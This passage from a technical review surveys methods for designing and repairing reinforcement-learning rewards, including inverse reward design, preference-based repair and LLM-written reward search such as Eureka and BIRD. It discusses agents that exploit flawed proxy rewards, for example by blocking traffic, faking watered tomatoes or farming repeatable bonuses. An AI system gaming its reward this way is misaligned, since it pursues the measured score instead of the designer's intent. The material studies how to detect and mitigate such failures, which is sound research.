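The experiments used randomly generated maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in testing. A robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that maximized the reward as written. This was also true when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of the ground and no lava detector. The method did worse when a classifier first assigned every square to a familiar category, because lava could then be mistaken for the target.

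The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the robot could ask the designer about cases where it is uncertain. Their method also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) instead allows any set of possible rewards for which the Bayesian calculation is feasible.

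A more serious limit is that the method assumes the reward produces the intended behaviour in training. The flawed traffic reward stops cars on the ramp in the environment it was designed for, so the method would treat the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wants. Many of Booth and colleagues' participants also wrote rewards that failed in layouts they had been asked to cover. Lowering β makes the robot rely less on the designer's reward, but it doesn't identify the mistake.

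### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

An agent can also be cautious without a model of the designer. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the score of an action when estimates of its value disagree:

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average estimate from several learned value functions, $\sigma_m$ is how much they disagree, and $\sigma_h$ is how much people disagree about the reward. The constants α, β and λ set the size of the discount. If the denominator is 2, an action with an estimated value of 8 scores 4 and loses to an action whose value is known to be 5. But when values are negative, the formula favors uncertain actions, because an uncertain −8 becomes −4 and beats a known −5. Singha's guarantees about the score therefore assume that the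 estimated value isn't negative.

In a grid of 100 squares with three traps that gave a misleading reward, a standard agent entered the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. The discounted agent entered them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Its average reward per episode was 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard agent. A large drop was to be expected because most of the standard agent's reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 is poor evidence that the discounted agent still did its task.

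The method assumes that rewards are more wrong where uncertainty is higher. The three annotators who supplied the human disagreement were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement among real people would reveal the errors. The method also wouldn't catch a mistake that nobody is uncertain about, such as maximising average traffic speed, which is easy to measure exactly but is the wrong objective.

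### Writing one reward for each environment

Designers can also give more evidence at the outset. When they write a separate reward for each environment, as in the studies by Ratner and Hadfield-Menell, the same inference can combine them. If $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward written for environment $\tilde M_i$, the plausible values of the true reward θ follow from

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)\right) P(\theta)$$

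Each environment can show a different trade-off. For example, a map with only dirt and grass shows how the designer ranks dirt against grass, and a map with grass and gravel shows how the designer ranks grass against gravel. The product is highest for rewards that fit both. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible rewards, without the worst-case planning used for lava.

The grid study had 30 participants and the robot-arm study had 60, all recruited from an online labour marketplace. Participants set the weights with sliders. On average, setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time than setting a single one and reduced regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward in new environments, by 69.8%. Participants also rated the separate process 84.6% higher for ease of use.

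Treating rewards as evidence accounted for only part of the improvement. Applying the same inference to the single reward also improved results, but separate rewards still gave significantly lower regret.

In further grid experiments, designing a separate reward for each environment had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two kinds, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, since every extra environment needs another reward.

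Participants also saw the correct trajectory and only had to find weights that produced it. This tests how well people can turn a known goal into reward weights. It leaves out cases where a designer hasn't thought of the right behaviour, or believes that a faulty reward will produce it.

### Correcting a reward with comparisons

Neither inverse reward design nor separate rewards can help much if the designer accepts bad behaviour as good. Preference-Based Reward Repair, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces, instead asks a person to judge what the trained agent does. It keeps the designer's reward $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ and adds a learned correction $g$:

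$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, records several of its attempts, and pairs them with attempts by a reference policy, such as an existing controller or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A person chooses the better attempt in each pair, and the program fits $g$ to all the choices so far.

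Many corrections could fit the same choices. Suppose the traffic proxy gives a return of 27 to an attempt that blocks the ramp and 25 to one that lets the car merge, and the person prefers the merge. The program could raise the return for merging or lower the return for blocking. It favours lowering the return for blocking, on the assumption that proxies usually go wrong by rewarding bad behaviour too much. The loss it minimises has three terms:

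$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction over the attempt τ. The first term is large when the corrected reward disagrees with the person's choices. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, and the second term penalizes any change to them. $D^-$ contains the other pairs, and the third term penalizes changes to the attempt the person preferred. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the program can still raise rewards if that is needed to fit the evidence.

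In the tomato task, the reference policy waters only a few of the tomatoes. With the first term alone, the program raised the reward for the squares that the reference policy visited, and the agent went to those squares and neglected the other tomatoes. With all three terms, the program mainly lowered the proxy reward for the sprinkler.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
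|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Pays for making dry tomatoes look watered | Waters a few tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Imitates simulated human drivers | 361 |
| Glucose | Uses cost instead of health | Imitates a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Imitates real government policies | 6,241 |

The main alternative learned a reward from scratch, with the same number of comparisons and with access to the reference policy's attempts. After two rounds, repair did substantially better in every task except traffic, where the two methods were about equal. Two rounds took 722 comparisons each for the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 for glucose and 12,482 for the pandemic task. In a larger set of nine runs per method, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of each task except traffic. No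 alternative was significantly better than repair in any round after the first comparisons.

After about 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the reward learned from scratch still gave the agent credit for standing on any tomato square, so the agent stayed on one instead of watering the rest. The comparisons had consistently favoured attempts that visited more tomatoes, but the learned reward did not reflect that only the first visit to each tomato counts.

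Repair depends on the written reward containing useful information. When the team replaced that reward with a random neural network in the tomato task, repair no longer reached near-optimal performance. The reference policy mattered less, and a random one worked about as well. Leaving the reward unchanged and penalising the agent for departing from the reference policy did worse than repair in these experiments, because the reference policies weren't good enough to stay close to.

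Under idealised conditions, including error-free comparisons, once further rounds stop changing the repaired reward, its best policy is at least as good as the reference policy, though it may still be far from the best possible. If the agent already beats the reference policy and the reward ranks the two correctly, the comparisons prompt little change to the reward. Longer training can also expose remaining errors. In the glucose task, the repaired reward worked when training lasted about as long as it had during the repair, but performance eventually deteriorated when training ran much longer.

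### Simulated judgements and real ones

A program, not a person, generated these thousands of comparisons from the true reward, choosing the better attempt with a probability that increased with the difference in return. If a person needed 30 seconds per comparison, two rounds would take about six hours for traffic and 104 hours for the pandemic. In the Lunar Lander study, a researcher judged only 148 pairs. The pandemic comparisons might take less work in practice, because the 6,241 in a round involve only 158 different attempts, which a person could perhaps rank directly.

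People may also choose differently from the program. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found flaws in the assumption that people compare short segments of behaviour only by the rewards within them. The repair experiments partly avoid this by comparing whole attempts, or thirds of attempts in the glucose task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn that a poor model of how people choose can lead to a poor learned reward, and study whether people can be influenced to choose more as the model assumes.

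In the tomato task, the repair still worked when choices were slightly noisier, but it did worse when the team doubled the noise setting. Doubling the setting means that a comparison that was right 90% of the time is now right only 75% of the time. Random noise is easier to correct than a consistent mistake, because more comparisons can average it out.

The team also relied on the true reward to choose some settings for learning the corrections. They used attempts by a policy trained on that reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. They chose settings for rewards learned from scratch in the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour repair, but both methods might perform worse in practice.

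### Repair compared with search

Automated specification search, unlike repair, can discard the designer's reward entirely. It usually chooses among many candidates using a task metric, which takes little effort to apply, so it can test as many rewards as the available compute allows. Repair needs a person in every round, but that person's judgements focus on how the behaviour produced by the current reward differs from that of a reference policy.

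This makes repair more useful when the metric may be wrong. If a search used average speed as its metric for the merging task, it would favour rewards that stop cars on the ramp, and testing more candidates would make it more likely to find them. A person comparing the same attempts could notice the stopped cars and reject those attempts. But if the recording showed only the highway, that person might also prefer the attempt with the blocked ramp, and the repair program would learn to reward it.

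## Trials of automated reward search

Even when a reward search runs unattended, people decide which rewards the program may consider and how it scores the results.

### Search before language models

Singh and colleagues searched by testing every reward on a fixed list. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used genetic programming, which scores a population of small programs, keeps the better ones and varies them at random to produce the next generation. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) reports that in the Hungry Thirsty task this method found better rewards than any on the fixed list, because the programs could use any number rather than a few preset values. Adding as many as four irrelevant variables slowed the search only a little. The gain over an ordinary reward for eating was slight in a stable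 world and larger when the world changed or the agent had little time to learn. A person supplied the fitness score, the variables a program could read and the set of grids.

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, restricted the search more but used much more computing power. To train a wheeled robot to reach a goal without hitting anything, they wrote six reward terms, including distance to the goal, collisions and clearance from obstacles. A program then chose the weights by how often trained policies reached the goal. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days. The resulting policy scored 0.90 in training, against 0.54 for a hand-tuned one, but in three unfamiliar buildings the gap narrowed to 89% against 86.5%. Some of the gain may have come from the neural networks, because the program tuned their sizes in a second stage.

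In a second task, the robot had to follow a path marked by waypoints, and the program could also adjust how close the robot had to come for a waypoint to count. Chiang and colleagues' task metric uses the same distance, so the program could have raised its score by increasing that distance. It selected 37 cm, not much more than the robot's 30 cm diameter.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) used the same approach to reweight the standard rewards of four simulated tasks. For a humanoid trained with SAC to travel as far as possible, tuning the reward did 489% better than tuning the algorithm's settings. In another task, where a humanoid has to stand up, the humanoid jumped and fell in a loop when the search maximised the benchmark's standard reward. When the search maximised height, the humanoid rose steadily but stopped just above a kneeling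 position.

### How Eureka works

In these weight-tuning searches, people still had to write the reward terms, but language models can write them too. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential system that does this in rounds.

Eureka gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task, general advice on writing rewards, and the parts of the simulator's code that define states and actions, but no existing reward. GPT-4 then independently writes 16 reward programs. Some don't run, but even if each had an 80% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about 3% of the time. In practice, at least one program ran in the first round of every task.

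Eureka then trains a policy with PPO under each working program and scores the policies by the task metric. It keeps the program that produced the best policy. It also compiles a report that lists the values of each reward term and the task metric at intervals during training. For example, if a term hardly changes, the agent probably isn't learning from it. GPT-4 receives the report with the winning program and writes 16 revisions, which may change constants, rewrite terms or add new ones. After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring program from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, so each task could take up to 400 trained policies.

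Their example of a robot hand that turns an object shows which mistakes this process corrects. The first program added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which paid the hand for keeping away. A revision replaced this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object faster than a limit of 0.5. With ω as the speed of rotation, its contribution to the reward above that limit is

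$$-0.2\,e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

The penalty is 0.2 just above the limit but about 0.001 when ω is 1.5, so spinning much too fast is penalized less than spinning slightly too fast. Ma and colleagues present this term as one of the improvements the search accumulated. Because Eureka evaluates a program by the policy it produces, it doesn't check whether each term does what its name suggests.

### One round on a simple task

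*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a round of Eureka on a task in which a simulated arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran, and Eureka trained a PPO policy for a million steps under each. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and reported how the values of that reward's terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred had changed during training. The model used this report to revise the reward.

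All eight rewards came from the same model and the same prompt, so a designer who asked for only one could have received the one that failed. But a reward tested with a single training run can succeed by luck. Suppose each of the eight worked in only one run out of four. The chance that at least one would succeed in its test is $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%, and the reward chosen would still fail in three out of four later runs.

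### Eureka's original results

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those that benchmark designers had written for 29 simulated tasks, covering ten kinds of robot. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 overall. When the team removed the values of individual reward terms from the reports, the average score on the first collection fell by 28.6%.

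The comparison was biased in both directions. It favored the human rewards because Ma and colleagues kept the PPO settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned to make those rewards work well. It favored Eureka because Eureka chose its rewards by the same metric that decided the comparison, while the designers may also have cared about things the metric leaves out, such as smooth motion.

Eureka also did not remove the need for other kinds of shaping. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, Ma and colleagues first trained it to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training on the spinning sequence with the same reward. A policy trained only on spinning never completed a full cycle.

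### Six methods under the same conditions

Later papers proposed many variations on Eureka, but they used different tasks, language models and training procedures, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduces the BIRD benchmark, which runs these methods in shared code. The paper compares six published methods on 21 tasks, with five or ten searches per method and task. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, and every method used the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks.

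Eureka was one of the six methods. RF-Agent arranges earlier rewards in a tree and selects which branch to extend, while R* mixes terms from different rewards. REvolve maintains several separate populations of rewards, and RDA uses a vision-language model to judge images of the agent's behaviour in place of a task score. CARD writes one reward per round and can reject that reward before training if the reward ranks stored failures above stored successes. CARD trained only four policies per search, so its budget did not match that of the other methods.

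REvolve did best on three of the four task groups, and RDA on the fourth. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than the team expected from a method using about a tenth of the training. Later rounds brought smaller gains, which the team attributes to the form of the rewards. Most are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights.

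The team then built two new methods by changing RDA one piece at a time. They tried 24 versions on four tasks and stopped when one had an average success rate 21 percentage points higher than RDA's. This version, ERA-U, still relies on a vision-language model's judgement. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by a score supplied with the benchmark.

ERA-S and ERA-U ranked first and second overall, and stayed there when the team excluded every task used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether ERA-U also beat REvolve. It is less clear which changes improved the methods. Only the first and last of the 24 versions trained at least 40 policies per search. The last version gained 21 points, while the version it built on had gained only one, so the larger budget may explain part of the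 increase.

### Which design choices helped

The BIRD team also tested 30 design choices by adding each to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of a policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the version at the end of training
- giving the language model summarised feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

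If none of the 30 choices had any real effect, about one would still look helpful by chance, so some of the four that looked helpful are probably real improvements. The other 26 may include useful choices whose effects were too small or too variable to detect on nine tasks.

Two central features of Eureka, the simulator's source code in the prompt and feedback on individual reward terms, showed no clear benefit. Ma and colleagues had found that removing the term-by-term feedback substantially reduced performance. Both results could be right, because Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 and tested different tasks. A stronger language model may need less detail to write a good revision.

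How much revising rewards helped also depended on the task. The team compared ways of dividing 16 candidate rewards between rounds, from a single round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On three harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback from earlier rounds helped. On the object-pushing task, a single round seemed to do better, but the difference was within the variation between searches.

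These results are a reason to be cautious about papers that introduce a single method and credit its success to a particular mechanism. For example, *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing reward terms and reusing them in later rounds. It reports an average score of 0.708 on ten manipulation tasks, 6.6% above the best earlier method, Eureka, which averaged 0.664. But the new method was best on only two of the ten tasks, and without the task of lifting a pot-like object with two hands, its lead over Eureka would shrink from 0.044 to 0.009. RF-Agent, designed to improve on searches like Eureka's, scored slightly below Eureka in the same comparison.

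The language model can matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, performance on three tasks fell to an average of 41% of the original. When they instead removed any one of the method's three main mechanisms, performance stayed at 53% or more. If a paper compares its method with published scores from an older model, its gains may therefore come from the newer language model. BIRD avoids this problem by using the same model for every method, but it doesn't show whether the methods would rank the same with a different model. It also covers only robot control.

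### Mistakes in rewards written by language models

A search can discard a reward that fails, but it may keep producing similar failures if the language model has no information about what went wrong. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined these failures in MiniGrid, a collection of grid tasks. In one task, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it normally receives a reward only at the end.

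One common mistake, which they call reward flooding, is to reward an action that the agent can repeat indefinitely. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. Reaching the goal in MiniGrid gives at most 1, so 50 steps forward give at least as much reward. The participant whose Hungry Thirsty agent could collect reward by drinking forever made the same kind of error.

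The other common mistake was misunderstanding the simulator, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions or trying to read information that didn't exist. The team's automatic code checks no longer detected this mistake when the prompt fully described the actions, observations and available information. A third, rarer problem was bonuses too small to guide the agent.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix such mistakes with a program that trains a policy for 500 episodes and looks for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If both the average reward and the success rate are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. The model can revise the reward up to three times before full training. The table shows the average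 success rate over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | One model-written reward | After diagnosis and revision | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

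Revision helped greatly on the first two tasks, where the steps towards the goal are easy to identify. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without an added reward than with any model-written reward. No approach worked on the last task.

The diagnosis itself accounts for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues asked for revisions but gave the model only the scores, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they added a fixed list of common mistakes, without saying which one the current reward seemed to contain, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap between this version and the full method was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from advice that a person can write once and put in every prompt.

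A stricter test supports this. The team gave the language model the same advice and full description of the simulator from the start, then measured the effect of revision. With three language models and two tasks, none of the six comparisons showed a significant benefit from revision after correction for multiple tests. Generating several rewards within the same training budget was also competitive.

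The warnings could also lower success. In a small test with three runs per condition, turning off the warning about reward flooding raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the model to change rewards that already worked.

Generating several candidate rewards makes sense for DoorKey because the standard deviation in success rate was 47.5 percentage points between rewards written from the same prompt, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward. A search that tests rewards by task success can reject those that give the agent too many bonuses, even if nobody has diagnosed the mistake.

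### Rewards that help only at some stages of learning

Eureka trains each policy from start to finish under one reward. This can be a poor test of the reward, because a dense reward may help early in training but later draw the agent away from the task, while a reward closer to the task may be useless until the agent has some skill. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rewards at several points during training.

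At each point, their method copies the learner, trains each copy for a short time under a different reward, and scores all the copies by the same task metric. If $z_t$ is the learner's state at step $t$, the score of reward $h$ is

$$J_t^{(L)}(h) = \text{Eval}\big(\text{Train}(z_t, r_h, L)\big)$$

Here $r_h$ is the reward function and $L$ is the length of the extra training. Copying the learner ensures that every reward is tested from the same level of skill. If one reward reliably performs best throughout, the method uses it alone. If one performs best early and another later, the method switches between them. If the results are unclear, it follows a cautious default rule. Comparing $K$ rewards at $M$ points adds $M \times K \times L$ steps of training, so the method suits small sets of candidates.

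The main experiment used a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. Early rankings of the rewards were unstable or favoured the dense reward, and one reward ranked first consistently only after the policy had improved. The table gives average success scores over eight runs.

| Training | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
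| Dense reward first, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for twice as long, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The extra training in the second row equals the amount used to compare the rewards. It accounts for much of the improvement in the highest score but none in the final score. The results varied widely between runs, and even the best schedule ended with less than half of its highest score.

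When language models wrote the candidate rewards, the benefit of starting with a dense reward depended on the set of candidates. The average highest score rose from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set and from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. Wu and colleagues don't recommend a fixed schedule for every task. Every method reached the maximum score in a ball-balancing task without needing a switch, and every method failed in a cube-stacking task. On the cabinet task, three simpler programs that chose rewards during training did worse than using the task reward throughout.

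A standard search could therefore reject two rewards that would work well in sequence, because each scores poorly alone. RDA, ERA-U and ERA-S might find such sequences by accident, since they start training each new policy from the best one so far instead of from scratch. But the resulting policy's success may depend on several rewards, and the final reward may not work for an untrained agent.

### What automation saves and what it costs

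Automated search replaces a designer's trial and error but requires many more training runs. The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four rewards each, while a search in BIRD usually trained 40 policies. Based on the published totals, each search took about five hours on eight virtual processors for Meta-World and 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor for HumanoidBench. A search made about 130 calls to language models on average and used about 1.5 million tokens, the small units of text these models process.

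Searches take much longer when training is slow. If each policy took a day to train, a search that trained 40 policies would take 40 days on one machine, or five days on eight. Using more than eight machines wouldn't help without changing the search, because each round depends on the results of the last. These papers report how well the agents performed, and some report how much computing the search used, but they don't measure how many hours of design work it saved.

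People still have to build the simulator, describe the task accurately and choose how to score the results. The BIRD team found mistakes in some of its own task descriptions. Meta-World already reports whether an attempt succeeded. For the other 11 tasks, the methods that used a benchmark signal ranked their candidates by the reference reward, although the language model never saw it. People had therefore already written a detailed reward for each of these tasks, and any mistake in it could affect the search. Such a search may find a reward that is easier to learn from, but it still needs the hand-written one. RDA and ERA-U instead rely on a vision-language model's judgement, which can also be wrong.

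Automation also doesn't prevent overfit rewards. Eureka adjusts each reward based on how one version of PPO learns from it, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward may perform very differently with another algorithm or other settings. Booth and colleagues' rankings suggest that the best of 40 rewards for PPO may be a poor choice for SAC. Faust and colleagues ran separate searches for these two algorithms, and Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to PPO.

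Overfitting matters less if repeating the search takes little compute, because an engineer who changes the algorithm can search again. A hand-written reward may need another round of manual tuning after such a change. But anyone who reuses a searched reward without repeating the search should first test it with their own algorithm, because its original score applies only to the learner used in the search.

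## Trials of searching observations, actions and episode rules as well

A reward search leaves people to write the rest of the specification. Observations and actions are also short pieces of code that a language model can write, but extending the search to them is difficult. Park and colleagues investigated this difficulty by mapping how the parts of an environment affect one another and by having Eureka design more than the reward.

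### Why improving one part at a time can fail

Suppose a robot's policy outputs motor torques, and the designer has tuned the reward for torques. The table gives invented scores for four versions of the specification.

| Action | Reward tuned for torques | Reward tuned for joint targets |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | 60 | 20 |
| Joint targets | 40 | 90 |

If a search starts from a design that scores 60 and changes one part at a time, the score falls to 40 or 20, so the search stops. Changing both parts together would have raised the score to 90. The starting design is a local optimum, meaning it scores higher than every design that differs from it in only one part.

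Park and colleagues looked for local optima in the three simulated tasks from their removal experiment. They compared environments that combined the benchmark's version of some parts with the unshaped version of others. They also traced a search that picks the best observations, then the best actions, then the best reward, and repeats until nothing improves. All three tasks had several local optima where this search would get stuck. Moving from one optimum to another required changing at least two parts at once, and sometimes four.

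A real search would be harder, because it would have to write the better version of each part instead of choosing one already written. But noise can also create local optima. Six parts with two versions each give 64 designs, and each design has six neighbours that differ from it in one part. If the scores were pure chance, each design would have a one in seven chance of scoring higher than all six, so about nine of the 64 would look like local optima. Only repeated training runs could show how many of the optima are real.

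### Giving Eureka more to design

For the second test, Park and colleagues used Eureka with GPT-4 on the benchmark's ANYmal task. They ran Eureka for its usual five rounds of 16 candidates and used human designs for every part it wasn't searching. The score is $\exp(-\text{distance from the command})$, so a perfect policy gets 1.

| Parts designed by Eureka | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.973 |
| Reward | 0.986 |
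| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

Eureka roughly matched the human design when it worked on one part and did far worse when it worked on two. Its own reward scored 0.986 with the human observations and actions, so good combinations existed and the low scores reflect Eureka's failure to find them.

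One likely reason is that both parts have to be good at once. If one in ten candidate rewards works and one in ten candidate observations works, a round of 16 pairs has an 81% chance of including a working reward but only a 15% chance of including a pair in which both work. A failed policy also gives the language model less information, because either part could have caused the failure. However, this result comes from one task and one language model from 2024.

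### Searching observations and rewards together

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had more success with LIMEN, a system described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes two programs, one that turns the simulator's raw state into observations and one that computes the reward. LIMEN trains three PPO policies with each pair of programs and scores the pair by the policies' average success rate.

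Eureka builds each round on the single best program so far, which can trap it near a local optimum. LIMEN instead keeps a varied archive of designs in a grid, sorted by the number of values in the observation and by the length and complexity of the reward program. Each cell holds the best design of its kind, so a design with ten observed values and a simple reward isn't replaced by a higher-scoring one with 200 values and a complicated reward. At each step, LIMEN picks a design from the archive, usually favouring high scores, and asks the language model to improve it. The prompt also includes other good designs and recent failures with their error messages.

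Each search tried 30 candidates, which typically filled 15 to 20 cells. A search took one to three hours on a graphics processor for grid tasks and six to seven hours for robot tasks. The language model cost $3 to $11 per search.

The three grid tasks were to pick up an object, to place one object next to another, and to complete a sequence of steps across four rooms. In the Panda task, a robot arm had to follow a moving point with an average error below 2 cm. In the Go1 task, a four-legged robot had to stay within an average of 10 cm of its starting point despite repeated pushes. Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches that changed only the observations or only the reward. They then retrained the best design from each search ten times.

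| Task | Both parts, score during search | Both parts, retrained | Best single-part search, retrained | Part searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, easy | 99% | 99% | 100% | Observations |
| Grid, medium | 97% | 99% | 99% | Observations |
| Grid, hard | 76% | 85% | 33% | Observations |
| Panda | 67% | 45% | 70% | Reward |
| Go1 | 55% | 48% | 44% | Reward |

Searching both the reward and the observations was clearly best on only one task. Its advantage is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance which of the two is limiting the agent. Searching only the reward gave 19% on the medium grid task and 1% on the hard one, where the default observations didn't show how objects were related. Searching only the observations gave 0% on Panda, where the agent had all the information it needed but was rewarded only for success.

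On Panda, searching over both observations and rewards did worse than searching over rewards alone, even though the search could have left the observations unchanged. Jaswal and colleagues attribute this to overly complex observations and suggest penalising their size. The language model tended to include too many values, such as 174 for picking up one object.

### How reliable the searched designs are

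Retraining gives a fairer score than the search, which tends to pick designs that scored well partly by chance. On the two robot tasks, where retraining lasted as long as training during the search, scores fell by 22 and 7 points. On the hard grid task, the score rose by 9 points, but retraining lasted 6 million steps instead of 5 million. In five further runs, the Panda design averaged 54%, so even ten runs leave considerable uncertainty.

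Results also vary between searches. Jaswal and colleagues repeated the grid searches five times. All five worked well on the easy and medium tasks, but on the hard task two reached 76% and 69% while three stayed below 10%. The main results come from the search that reached 76%, the best of the five. A typical search would have done much worse than the reported result, and observations alone, at 33%, could easily have scored higher. Repeating the search is a practical remedy when each one takes so few resources. If two in five searches succeed, running five gives a 92% chance that at least one will.

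Feedback from earlier candidates seemed to help. When the language model wrote 30 designs independently, they averaged 2.1% on the medium grid task and 0.8% on the hard one, and even the best fell far short of LIMEN's design. In the DoorKey and KeyCorridor experiments, by contrast, revision gave no significant benefit once the prompt contained good advice. The model may have more to learn from failure when it writes observations from raw state. But Jaswal and colleagues didn't test LIMEN without its archive, and they used a newer language model and different tasks than Park and colleagues did, so we can't credit LIMEN's better results to the archive alone.

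A reward can also contain an error even when the success rate is high. In the easy grid task, the agent gets 10 for picking up a pyramid, but the published reward code also gives it 1 for every step it faces the pyramid, minus a step penalty of 0.005. Waiting one step in front of the pyramid gains 0.995 and, with a discount factor of 0.99, reduces the value of the pickup by only about 0.1. The best policy under this reward is to wait there until the 80-step episode is nearly over, then pick up the pyramid. Jaswal and colleagues write that the reward preserves the correct best policy, but this is true only if the time taken doesn't matter. Their metric counts any pickup within 80 steps as a success, so the search had no basis for rejecting the bonus.

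Which part is useful to search can also depend on the learning algorithm. *LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) used a language model to write rewards and extra observations for teams of agents that have to reach landmarks. In one task, a new reward increased landmark coverage by a third with MAPPO but reduced it with VDN. In another, VDN gained 35% from a new reward, while QMIX gained nothing from one but gained 28% from new observations.

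### Choosing from a fixed menu

A search doesn't need a language model if people list the options first. Wolgast and Nieße (2025) took this approach for electricity grids in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design for Learning the Optimal Power Flow*. In an optimal power flow problem, an operator sets equipment such as generators and batteries to minimise a cost without overloading lines or breaking voltage limits. Conventional solvers can be slow, so a trained policy could be useful when an operator needs many answers quickly.

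Wolgast and Nieße defined 15 choices. Five concerned the reward, including how heavily to penalise broken limits. Three set the mix of real and randomly generated grid conditions used in training, and five determined whether to add redundant measurements to the observation. The other two were the number of steps in an episode and how to scale actions.

The scaling option deals with limits that change over time. A solar panel can't produce full power at night, so many actions would be impossible. With automatic scaling, the policy's output $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the power within the range available in the current state $s$:

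$$P_{\text{set}} = P_{\min}(s) + a\,\big(P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)\big)$$

Without it, $a$ covers the equipment's full nominal range, and the simulator clips impossible values. If weak wind limits a turbine to half power, setting $a$ to 0.6 or 0.8 has the same effect, so the agent can't learn which is better.

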